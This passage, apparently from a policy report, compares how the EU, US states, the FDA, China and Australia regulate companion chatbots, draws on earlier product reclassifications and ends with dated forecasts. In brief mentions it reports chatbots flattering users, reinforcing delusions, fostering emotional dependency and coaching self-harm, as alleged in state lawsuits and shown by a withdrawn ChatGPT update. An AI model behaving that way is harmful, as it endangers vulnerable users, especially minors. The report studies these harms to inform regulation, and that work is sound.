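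For companion chatbots, however, the overlap is limited because the DSA often may not apply to them. The Commission's May review listed it among the existing safeguards "when applicable." Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) wrote in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* that the law had so far left these chatbots in a regulatory grey zone. The DSA's platform duties were written for services where users share things with the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that description well.

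Child-rights and consumer groups mostly support the new proposals but want more. Eurochild welcomed the KIDS Act in October as a necessary step, and said in November that the Digital Fairness Act had promising safeguards but also parts that needed more scrutiny. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, calls the AI Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble." It asks lawmakers to recognize psychological harm from dependency and to add stricter duties for immersive companions to the Act itself. This would protect adults, whom the KIDS Act does not cover.

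The Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose researchers had posed as 13-year-olds to test ChatGPT, would rather the EU extend the DSA. CCDH (2026) wants the Commission to clarify that the DSA applies to all chatbots, and to treat the largest ones as very large search engines, which must assess and reduce the risks their services create. It also wants lawmakers to create a separate category for chatbots when the EU reviews the DSA in 2027.

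## The response in the United States and other countries, 2025 to 2026

Since the first lawsuits over companion chatbots, the US federal and state governments have moved in different directions. The FDA eased its policy on wellness products in January 2026 and has not regulated chatbots sold for companionship. State legislatures have passed laws that cover these chatbots regardless of what their makers claim about them. Twelve states had such a law by September 2026, and in October New York added a much stricter one for minors.

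### Three steps at FDA

At their November 2025 meeting on AI for mental health, FDA's outside advisers also weighed several hypothetical products. They were most comfortable with a chatbot that a doctor could prescribe to an adult with major depression. They wanted studies of suicide risk, a one-tap button for reaching a person and limits on how long patients could use it. When FDA staff asked about prescribing one to depressed children, the 11 members sat in silence. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," said Ami Bhatt, the chair, according to McKay (2025), in *A New Mental Health Rx?*

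Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the advisers that people clearly use entertainment chatbots for mental health needs. In one study she cited, about half of chatbot users said they had used one for psychological support. But FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) limited the discussion to products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, which excluded entertainment chatbots. It also acknowledged that most mental health apps are consumer wellness products that FDA never reviews.

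On January 6, 2026, FDA reissued its wellness guidance without asking for public comment. The main change let more wearables estimate measures such as blood pressure without meeting device rules. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (law firm alert, National Law Review, 2026) described this as a significant widening of the unregulated space, while Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* concluded that the new guidance was not a wholesale revision. For chatbots, Honigman's view is more accurate, because FDA had accepted claims about stress and self-esteem since 2016.

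FDA's reissued guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), keeps the risk test that chatbots pass easily. One of its questions is whether a technology could endanger people without specific controls. That is broad enough to cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but FDA's examples, such as tanning lamps, all involve physical effects on the body.

In a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, the FDA suggested judging the risk of medical devices that use generative AI on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, ranging from giving information, to directing a user's actions, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. Software that adjusts a patient's insulin by itself would score high on both.

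The paper asks 26 questions and changes no rules. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and that key guidance followed only years later. It also notes that FDA did not explain how the two scales relate to classes I, II and III, or which chatbots count as devices.

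None of the three steps covers a companion app that makes no medical claim, because each starts from the legal definition of a device, which depends on intended use. The advisers discussed only products meant for psychiatric conditions, the discussion paper covers only medical devices, and under the wellness policy FDA staff are not to examine low-risk products without a medical purpose. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) defended this distinction, contrasting ordinary chatbots with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps that FDA regulates because their makers market them as treatments.

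Reason's claim that mental health chatbots "clearly" fall outside the device rules is too strong. According to FDA's briefing for the advisers, a product's design or distribution can also show what the company intends it for. FDA could therefore argue that an app offering a character called a psychologist is a device, even if the company never advertised treatment, but it would have to choose to bring that case.

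Device status might not help much anyway, because the discussion paper's scale rates the consequences of wrong answers. A companion can make a lonely user more dependent through months of pleasant replies, none of them factually wrong. FDA is also loosening its requirements for some products that do offer treatment. According to MedTech Dive, the agency's TEMPO pilot lets participating companies sell their products without prior authorization while they collect data on real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone through an AI voice.

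### Twelve state laws

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve state laws. New York's took effect first, on November 5, 2025. It required companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they were talking to a machine, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. California's law followed in January 2026 and Hawaii's later that year. The other nine take effect in 2027.

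| Duty | States |
|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | All 12 |
| Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help | All 12 |
| Give minors extra protection | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| Estimate users' ages | Colorado and Georgia |
| Stop the chatbot from claiming to be human to any user | Washington |
| Keep minors away from any companion that could foreseeably harm them in listed ways | Connecticut |

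Most of the laws define a companion chatbot as one that seems human and keeps up a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition depends on how the chatbot behaves, a company can't escape the law by rewriting its advertising. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. All the states with these laws except Hawaii exempt bots used for business purposes, such as customer service.

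In most of these states, the extra duties toward minors apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. A company that asks users few questions may not learn enough for the duties to apply. Colorado and Georgia address this by requiring companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, although Georgia ties the effort to the risk of sexually explicit content.

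Oregon has the most demanding crisis rule. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting a referral, the company must provide further help based on clinical best practice. Repeated referrals like those OpenAI cited in its defense in the Raine case would not satisfy the rule.

California's 2025 law also requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. These figures won't measure injuries, and companies with better detection will report more referrals, so officials will have to interpret the counts carefully.

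### New York and California in 2026

New York's 2025 law had no special rules for minors. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for anyone under 18. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, claim to have a relationship with them or present its output as personal opinion, according to Fox Rothschild. It also may not flatter them, send them sexually explicit messages or encourage secrecy or self-harm.

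The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, about nine weeks after the signing. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that providers will have to check ages by more than one method, including at least one that doesn't need a government ID, and then delete the age data. *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 and that New Yorkers will be able to report violations on a public website. Courts could also order a company to shut down a chatbot or destroy data.

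Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, doubted that companies could tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported her view that several categories were broad or undefined. Her doubt is reasonable for flattery, since a tutoring bot that praises a weak essay might break the law. But New York's list should be easier to enforce than the EU's proposed ban on features likely to create emotional dependency, because an investigator can find a claim of friendship in a transcript without proving that the child became dependent.

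California took a different approach with a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. It requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children every year, publish the assessment, show what they did to reduce the risks and submit to an independent audit. Because companies identify the dangers themselves, the law can cover new ones as they appear, but its effectiveness depends heavily on how strict the auditors are. Europe's notified bodies, which makers also chose and paid, missed the fraud at PIP for years.

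Neither state requires companies to get permission before launching a chatbot, so both laws resemble the special controls for class II devices more than premarket approval. Gluck expects other states to consider copying these laws when legislatures meet again in 2027.

Some legislatures have moved more slowly. Two Virginia bills on companion chatbots and minors failed in 2026, and lawmakers referred them for study to a commission that has two full-time staff, according to *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026).

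### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June, and 42 states are investigating the company. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, while Governors Hochul and Newsom are Democrats, so the pressure on chatbot companies comes from both parties.

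The states allege that ChatGPT wins people's trust by being agreeable, then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches users to harm themselves. Their complaints also cover issues well beyond companionship. The states accuse OpenAI of creating rogue "cyberhacking agents" and want courts to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

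The states sued mainly under consumer protection laws, which forbid companies from misleading the public about a dangerous product. They can win by showing that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it knew otherwise, without having to show that ChatGPT belongs in any risk tier. New Mexico used this approach against Meta and won $375 million in penalties and another $567 million in relief.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards around suicide and sex. The states' allegations may all predate that version, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), but the states say it is far from clear that it is safer. Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the protections did not work as intended.

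A settlement could change products faster than a statute. In August 2026 Meta agreed to strengthen its child-safety measures and pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI is similarly asking for state policies that cover the whole AI industry and "not just one company."

### Congress, the FTC and the White House

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can lead to lawsuits, but it only requires the companies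 to answer the questions.

Senators have proposed several bills:

- The GUARD Act, from October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions altogether.
- The CHAT Act would let minors use them with a parent's consent.
- The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications.

Levy reported in late October 2026 that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

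The federal government has tried harder to restrain the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for legislation to override many of those laws, but not state child-safety laws. That exemption should protect much of what the twelve states require for minors, but it gives less protection to rules that cover adults, such as Washington's.

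### How the companies responded

Industry lobbying has had mixed results. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that technology trade groups had opposed. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom said it might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether. His objection has some force, because a language model can produce almost anything if a user tries hard enough. The same objection applies equally to Connecticut's law, which uses a similar test.

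New York's Assembly unanimously passed the 2026 bill despite strong opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, told colleagues that they had to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's.

Companies have also changed their products before any law required it. Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. The announcement came a year after Garcia sued and one day after senators introduced the GUARD Act, so it was voluntary only in a narrow sense. Vaginal mesh makers similarly left the market while FDA was still preparing stricter rules. But a company can reverse its own policy, and a teenager who loses access to one companion can switch to a general chatbot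 with many of the same features.

In court, companies rely partly on the First Amendment. OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech. The judge in the Garcia case declined to accept that argument at an early stage. Consumer protection suits partly avoid this defense, because the Constitution gives little protection to a company's false claims about its own product.

New York's law looks more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, since it lists kinds of statements that a chatbot may not make. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors on First Amendment grounds. New York could answer that its law regulates how a product behaves toward a child, and that a chatbot professing affection is not a person expressing an opinion. Courts have not settled whether such a law regulates speech or a product's behavior.

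### The case against new rules and for them

ITIF counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026 and warned that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. It opposes age checks for every user, time limits set by law and bans for minors. It wants phones and computers to carry a "child flag" that parents switch on once. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child if it is on. ITIF also supports rules on how chatbots respond to children who talk about suicide.

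The flag would collect less personal data than New York's age checks. But it would not have kept Sewell Setzer off Character.AI, whose age rating at the time allowed him to use it. A flag helps only if someone has already decided that the content is unsuitable for children. The complaint that the laws are a patchwork is fair, but all twelve have the same core requirements, and a company could handle most of the differences by following the strictest version everywhere.

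The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, accepted FDA's two scales as a way to think about risk but told the agency not to let them become a "de facto new classification system." It feared that small differences in how FDA described a product would lead to very different burdens, and that companies would design around the boundaries. Magnet sellers did so by relabeling their sets for older users, and e-cigarette makers by switching to synthetic nicotine. The Chamber concludes that duties should rise gradually with risk, but these examples could also support defining products by what they do, as most of the state laws have.

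Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, wants to regulate companions much as the FDA regulates drugs and devices. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) distinguishes harms from missing safeguards, harms from designs that create dependence, and the loss of social skills as chatbots replace people. She argues that most state laws deal only with missing safeguards. Under her proposal, companies would have to show before launch that a companion has working safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Regulators would judge a product by its effect on health, whatever its maker intended.

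Many companions are already on sale, so Bernstein considers recall the most urgent tool. She argues that proposals like the GUARD Act, which critics call bans, are really recalls, because they take an unsafe product away from children until its maker redesigns it. She also thinks no company can make a safer, less absorbing companion on its own without losing users to competitors. Meta's and OpenAI's requests for industry-wide rules fit that argument.

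The comparison with recalls is weaker because a recall normally ends when the maker fixes the product, whereas the GUARD Act as introduced would bar minors from AI companions no matter how safe the products became. Bernstein says her approach would not require expanding the FDA's authority, but the legal definition of a device depends on intended use, so a test based on effects would probably need an act of Congress. Companies would also struggle to prove before launch that a companion does not displace friendships, because that harm might take years to appear.

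### China and Australia

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The rules would protect adults as well as children. Services would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a service for emotional companionship.

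The draft would also require a provider to undergo a security assessment once it reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Regulators could then leave small experiments alone and look closely at a companion before it reached tens of millions of people, without first deciding whether it was a medical product. But in China the security assessment also serves the state's control of political content, which limits how far other countries could copy it.

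Australia has relied on codes that industry writes and the government enforces. In September 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered codes that cover companion chatbots, and they took effect in March 2026. Companies whose chatbots can produce sexual content or material that encourages self-harm must check users' ages and keep that material from children. Penalties for breaches can reach A$49.5 million. In October 2025 the Commissioner also ordered four companion companies, including Character.AI's maker, to explain how they protect children.

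This is a faster version of how the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission turns voluntary standards for baby products into law. The Australian codes mainly restrict what chatbots may show to children. They do much less about a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects but encourages a child to depend on it.

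## What the record predicts for companion chatbots

New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, about eight years after Replika went on sale. Of twelve earlier products that governments moved to stricter duties, only magnet sets were moved faster after going on sale. But New York was the first of fifty states to act, while the dates for the earlier products are when national regulators acted.

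### Twelve moves compared

Regulators proposed some of these moves more than once. The table gives the proposal that led to the binding duty, and for magnet sets it gives the first rule. Some official warnings may have come earlier than the year shown.

| Product | First sale | First warning | Proposal | Duties bind | Trigger | Who resisted, and how | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine (US) | 1930s | 1965 | 1971 | 1971 | New drug law of 1970 | Manufacturers, by lobbying Congress | Legal output fell by about four-fifths |
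| Hydrocodone pills (US) | Before 1970 | 2004 | 2014 | 2014 | 2012 law ordering an FDA meeting | Pharmacists, patients and companies, by comments and lobbying | Prescriptions fell 22% in a year |
| Low-dose codeine (Australia) | Before 2010 | 2010 | 2015 | 2018 | Dependence and ibuprofen injuries | Pharmacy owners, by proposing a database | Poison-center calls fell by half |
| Pseudoephedrine (New Zealand) | Before 2009 | 2009 | 2009 | 2011 | Gangs making methamphetamine | Little at first, then the ACT party | Parliament reversed it in 2024 |
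| Silicone breast implants (US) | 1962 | 1982 | 1990 | 1991 | Class III rule of 1988 | Makers, with thin applications | Off general sale from 1992 to 2006 |
| Metal-on-metal hips (US) | Before 1976 | 2011 | 2013 | 2016 | Foreign registries and a 2010 recall | Petitioners who wanted class II | No total hip has approval |
| Vaginal mesh (US) | 2002 | 2008 | 2014 | 2018 | FDA's 2011 review of studies | A few commenters; most makers simply left | FDA ordered the last products off sale |
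| Inclined sleepers (US) | 2009 | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | Deaths and a biomechanics study | Fisher-Price, through a standards committee | Slope limit, then a ban by Congress |
| Magnet sets (US) | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2015 | Injuries to children | Zen Magnets, in court | Court struck down the rule; new rule in 2022 |
| E-cigarettes (US) | 2007 | 2009 | 2014 | 2016 | 2010 court ruling | Importers, in court | Unauthorized brands still sell widely |
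| Tanning lamps (US) | Before 1976 | 1979 | 2013 | 2014 | 2009 cancer classification | Unclear | Label against use by minors |
| Surgical staplers (US) | 1960s | 2019 | 2019 | 2021 | 41,000 problem reports | Nobody | Special controls |

The full dates give these gaps:

| Gap | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning to proposal | None (pseudoephedrine) | About 5 years | 34 years (tanning lamps) |
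| Proposal to binding duties | 6 weeks (amphetamine) | About 2 years 5 months | 4 years 2 months (vaginal mesh) |
| First sale to binding duties | About 6 years (magnet sets) | About 30 years, for the ten with known dates | More than 50 years (staplers) |

The twelve cases vary too much for an average to describe them well. Five went from warning to proposal in under two years, six took between nearly five and ten years, and tanning lamps took 34. Including tanning lamps raises the average from about four years to about six and a half.

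A gap can also be short because the warning came late. The FDA had been receiving reports about staplers, and had doubts about metal-on-metal hips, for years before it said much to the public.

### Larger samples of drugs

Twelve cases are few, and medicines offer a much larger sample. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, collected medicines that regulators or companies took off the market in at least one country because of harm, almost all of them between 1953 and 2013. These are the median delays, with the range for the middle half of the drugs in parentheses:

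| Interval | All drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6 to 34) | 10 years (3 to 19) |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years (1 to 15) | 3 years (0 to 8) |

The six-year median is close to the five years between warning and proposal for the twelve products, and the spread is just as wide. But the two intervals start and end at different events. A doctor's first published report usually comes before any official warning, and a withdrawal goes further than most moves to a stricter tier.

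The measured delay depends heavily on the starting point. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* cites a median of only about one year between the first report of a reaction suggesting that a drug should be withdrawn and the drug's withdrawal.

Newer drugs seem to have been withdrawn faster partly because of how the sample works. A drug launched in 1960 could be included even if it was withdrawn after 50 years on sale, but one launched in 2000 could be included only if it was withdrawn within 13 years. The sample therefore leaves out slow withdrawals of recent drugs, which hadn't happened yet. Earlier reports of harm didn't lead to faster withdrawals.

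Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) instead studied all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. A college library post, *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, reproduces their abstract. Over a median of nearly 12 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had a new safety event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind of warning on an American drug label), 59 safety communications and only three withdrawals.

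FDA finds problems sooner when it approves drugs on early evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. FDA took safety action on 69% of them, at a median of 2.2 years, and two left the market for safety reasons.

### Products that never moved

The list of twelve products includes only cases where a government acted, so it can't show how often governments fail to act. Table saws, for example, are missing because the Commission never brought them under a mandatory rule. Similarly, someone who studied only the three withdrawals among Downing's 222 drugs would conclude that harmful drugs leave the market.

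This bias affects estimates of both how likely regulators are to move a product and how long they take. Suppose 100 products cause similar harm, and regulators move 20 of them after an average of six years and never move the other 80. A list of only the moved products would suggest that regulators act in about six years, though they never move most products.

The twelve cases therefore can't show how likely a government is to move a product into a stricter category after serious complaints. That would take a list of all products that drew such complaints, including those whose complaints were forgotten, and nobody seems to have made one. The cases can suggest how long a move takes once a government has started and what tends to slow it down.

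With fifty state legislatures working on chatbot laws, the first law will come sooner than a typical one. Onakpoya and colleagues similarly dated each drug by its first withdrawal anywhere. Of their drugs, 39% were withdrawn in only one country, so other governments may not follow the first to pass a chatbot law.

### Reporting, victims and legal routes

Mandatory reporting does not appear to have made regulators act sooner. American device makers must report deaths and serious injuries, yet regulators did not act faster on devices than on the other products. The gap between warning and proposal was seven weeks for staplers, 20 months for hips, five and a half years for mesh and more than eight years for breast implants, a spread about as wide as that for the drugs and consumer goods. The decisive evidence on hips and mesh came from registries and published studies, which also include patients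 who weren't hurt.

Reporting works even less well for AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports that FDA received about AI medical devices from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices. None included the location of the event, and 73% didn't record whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two reports recorded a death, but according to the descriptions, the device was not the cause in either case.

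FDA's form sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Babic and colleagues point out that an AI device can fail in ways that don't fit those categories, such as working badly for one group of patients. Similarly, a chatbot may make a teenager dependent on it without malfunctioning.

Regulators can be slow to act even after deaths. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) covers 95 drugs that left the market in at least one country after patients died. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn somewhere within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years. The delay did not shorten consistently over 60 years.

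How people died mattered more. Drugs were withdrawn an average of 13 years after the first death when the deaths came from overdoses, and four years after it when patients had taken a normal dose. The overdose group had only 12 drugs, so the difference is uncertain, but other products fit the pattern. People could blame hydrocodone users and table saw owners for their own injuries, and regulators took more than a decade to propose a rule for each product.

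The Commission went from warning to proposal within about a year and a half for both infant sleepers and magnets, which harmed babies and toddlers nobody could blame. But blameless victims did not always bring quick action, since young children kept strangling in window cords while the industry revised its voluntary standard.

Whether regulators have an open legal route best explains how long a move takes after it is proposed. The two American drug moves took six weeks and seven months because a single agency could complete them. Device moves took between 14 months and more than four years, partly because the law gives makers time to collect evidence. The three American consumer products, counting e-cigarettes, all took more than two years. But an open route doesn't ensure that anyone will use it, as the long wait over hydrocodone showed.

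These patterns come from only a dozen cases, which several explanations could fit, but the patterns match chatbots fairly well. Nobody has to report a chatbot injury, and the best-known victims were teenagers. The legal route to stricter regulation is closed at FDA and nearly closed under the AI Act, but it is open in state legislatures, which have produced most of the binding rules.

### Focusing events

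Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon used the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and Thomas Birkland tested it in *After Disaster* (1997) on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland found that an event mattered more when an organized group already had a remedy to promote. Scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake preparation, but no comparable group did so for hurricanes.

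The clearest example in the product cases is the accidental release of data on the Rock 'n Play in 2019, which led to a recall within two weeks, but the rule took three more years. Other events, such as the 1990 television program on breast implants and the vaping injuries of 2019, drew attention to the wrong danger.

Critics have good reasons to be careful with the idea of focusing events. Kingdon thought that an event rarely puts an issue on the agenda unless people were already concerned about it. Researchers may also label an event "focusing" after they learn that a law followed, and ignore similar events that led nowhere. Rob DeLeo, Birkland and two colleagues argued in 2021 that the original definition fits slow crises such as pandemics poorly. It may also fit companion chatbots poorly, because their harm can develop over months of conversation.

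Sewell Setzer's death became a public event only when his mother sued, almost eight months later. New York passed its first companion law before the Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025, so their case can't explain that law, but it probably influenced the stricter laws that followed. California's 2026 statute on children and chatbots is known as Adam's Law, presumably after Adam Raine. Child-safety groups also had draft rules ready when his parents sued, as Birkland's work would suggest.

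### The four dates for chatbots

| | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 2017 | 2017 |
| First official warning | February 2, 2023, in Italy | February 2, 2023, in Italy |
| Formal proposal | Early 2025 | September 17, 2026 |
| Stricter duties bind | November 5, 2025; more for minors on January 1, 2027 | Not yet |

Italy's order against Replika applied to one company, so it was closer to a recall than to a reclassification. It came between five and six years after Replika's launch. New York's first duties followed two years and nine months after the order, and the Commission proposed the KIDS Act three years and seven months after it. The last interval is shorter than the five-year median between warning and proposal for the twelve products, but Parliament and the Council still have to approve the act.

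New York's 2025 law is also much less strict than most of the earlier moves, and closer to a warning label than to premarket approval. If the delay from first sale is measured instead to the ban on unsafe features for minors, it is more than nine years, about the same as for e-cigarettes. For the United States as a whole, the delay has not ended.

The EU's disclosure duty does not count as a move into a stricter risk category, since companion chatbots were in the tier with that duty from the start. The duty began to apply only in August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

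### Where the comparison holds

Companion chatbots most resemble the earlier products in how companies use claims to avoid a stricter risk category, as Replika's maker, NJOY and the magnet sellers all did. In each case the regulator's authority depended on how the company described the product, even though the product itself stayed the same. Governments eventually closed each gap by writing a rule that covered the product under any description, as most state chatbot laws do.

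As with the earlier products, little is known about the total harm from chatbots. FDA relied on injury reports that missed most mesh erosions, and the European Commission (2026) relied on a database of news reports. The Commission acknowledged that many entries were too brief to classify, so it gave few exact proportions and described most findings in terms like "substantial part." Trials and registries later corrected the count for mesh, but chatbots have neither.

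### Where it breaks down

A company can change a chatbot for every user overnight, unlike a mesh implant, which stays the same after surgery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors less than four weeks after announcing the change. A chatbot recall could therefore work far better than the recall of the Rock 'n Play, after which some daycare centers kept using inclined sleepers.

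Because chatbots change quickly, evidence about them also goes out of date. The main results of FDA's vaginal mesh studies took about a decade to appear, and a study of a companion chatbot that took that long would describe a product that no longer existed. A company could also make its chatbot more dangerous in an update without telling anyone.

Medical AI is easier to track than companion chatbots, which companies can change without leaving a public record. Regulators already assign medical devices to risk categories, and recalls are public. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, at a median of 1.2 years after the FDA authorized them. The comparison with companion chatbots is rough, because most of those devices read medical scans and many were too new to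 have been recalled yet.

Companion chatbots are also harder to define. Magnet sets were easy to identify, but the same chatbot can help with homework and act as a girlfriend. The CHAT Act, a bill in Congress, covers AI designed for the primary purpose of simulating companionship, a definition that *Breaking Down the CHAT Act* discusses. That test could leave out ChatGPT. Yet Frei, Kartheuser and Sparzynski argue in *Leveling Up Regulation* that the bill reaches too far and would treat fairly harmless entertainment products as emotional companions. Both complaints can be right, because a chatbot's intended purpose is a poor guide to how people use it.

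Adam's Law avoids some of this difficulty by starting from the user. It requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). American device law has a similar default for new types of device. Adults would get a more restricted product or lose some privacy.

The hardest problem that sets chatbots apart from earlier products is proving that they caused harm. A surgeon can see eroded mesh, and laboratories could trace the vaping injuries to an oil, but no test can show that a chatbot caused a suicide. But unlike an implant, a chatbot leaves a complete transcript, so investigators can see what was said in a single case even when they can't tell how much it mattered. That helps courts more than regulators, who need to know how often harm occurs.

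### Predictions to the end of 2028

These six predictions can each be checked by a set date. The percentages are rough judgments.

At least 18 states will have companion chatbot laws by December 31, 2027 (85% likely). Twelve states had one by September 2026, and most of those laws passed that year. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills in 2026, and all fifty legislatures meet in regular session in 2027. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's September package also limits chatbot sessions, which gives other states more to copy. The strongest reason to doubt this forecast is that Congress could override state laws in a deal that technology companies want. States may also wait for the first court rulings.

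A federal court will probably have blocked at least part of one of these laws by the same date (60%). Courts struck down the magnet and window covering rules, and New York's list of things a chatbot may not tell a minor is open to a First Amendment challenge. But companies may not want to sue for the right to let chatbots tell children they are their friends. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in 2025, which may make judges more willing to accept laws that protect minors.

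The European Union will not add companion chatbots to the AI Act's high-risk list before August 2, 2028 (95% likely). The Commission lacks the power to add most of them itself. *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it also missed its August 2025 deadline for the first annual review. High-risk duties apply from December 2, 2027, so officials will have only eight months of experience with them before their review of the list's areas is due. Lawmakers could still act on their own. They added the ban on fake nudes to a pending bill within months, and a widely reported death in Europe might persuade them to do something similar.

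There is an 85% chance that Article 14 of the KIDS Act will not bind any company before July 2028. The EU's Digital Services Act took more than three years from proposal to full effect, and its device regulation took more than eight. The KIDS Act would also place heavy demands on platforms. According to LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, they would have to submit compliance plans and put new products before an independent auditor, and could face fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby, already objects that the proposal duplicates existing law. The best argument for a faster result is that parents, several governments and the Commission's president all want limits soon, and lawmakers could pass the chatbot rules first.

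There is a 90% chance that FDA will not require premarket review before the end of 2028 for any companion chatbot sold without a medical claim. Its authority over a product depends on the product's intended use, it relaxed its wellness policy in 2026, and it has moved no device type to a higher class since 2021. However, it could start treating a chatbot's design as evidence of intended use, as it once tried to do with e-cigarettes, and this could take only a warning letter instead of a new rule. The most likely target would be a product that poses as a therapist.

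Teenagers will probably keep using companions despite the new laws. Common Sense Media found in 2025 that about half of American teenagers used one regularly. If it repeats the survey and publishes the results by the end of 2028, there is a 70% chance that the share will still be at least 40%. Earlier restrictions on hydrocodone and flavored e-cigarettes pushed some users to substitutes, and a teenager who loses a companion app can turn to a general assistant, which the laws may or may not cover. However, high school vaping fell by about three-quarters from 2019 to 2025 even though illegal products stayed easy to buy, so teenage habits can change faster than supply does.
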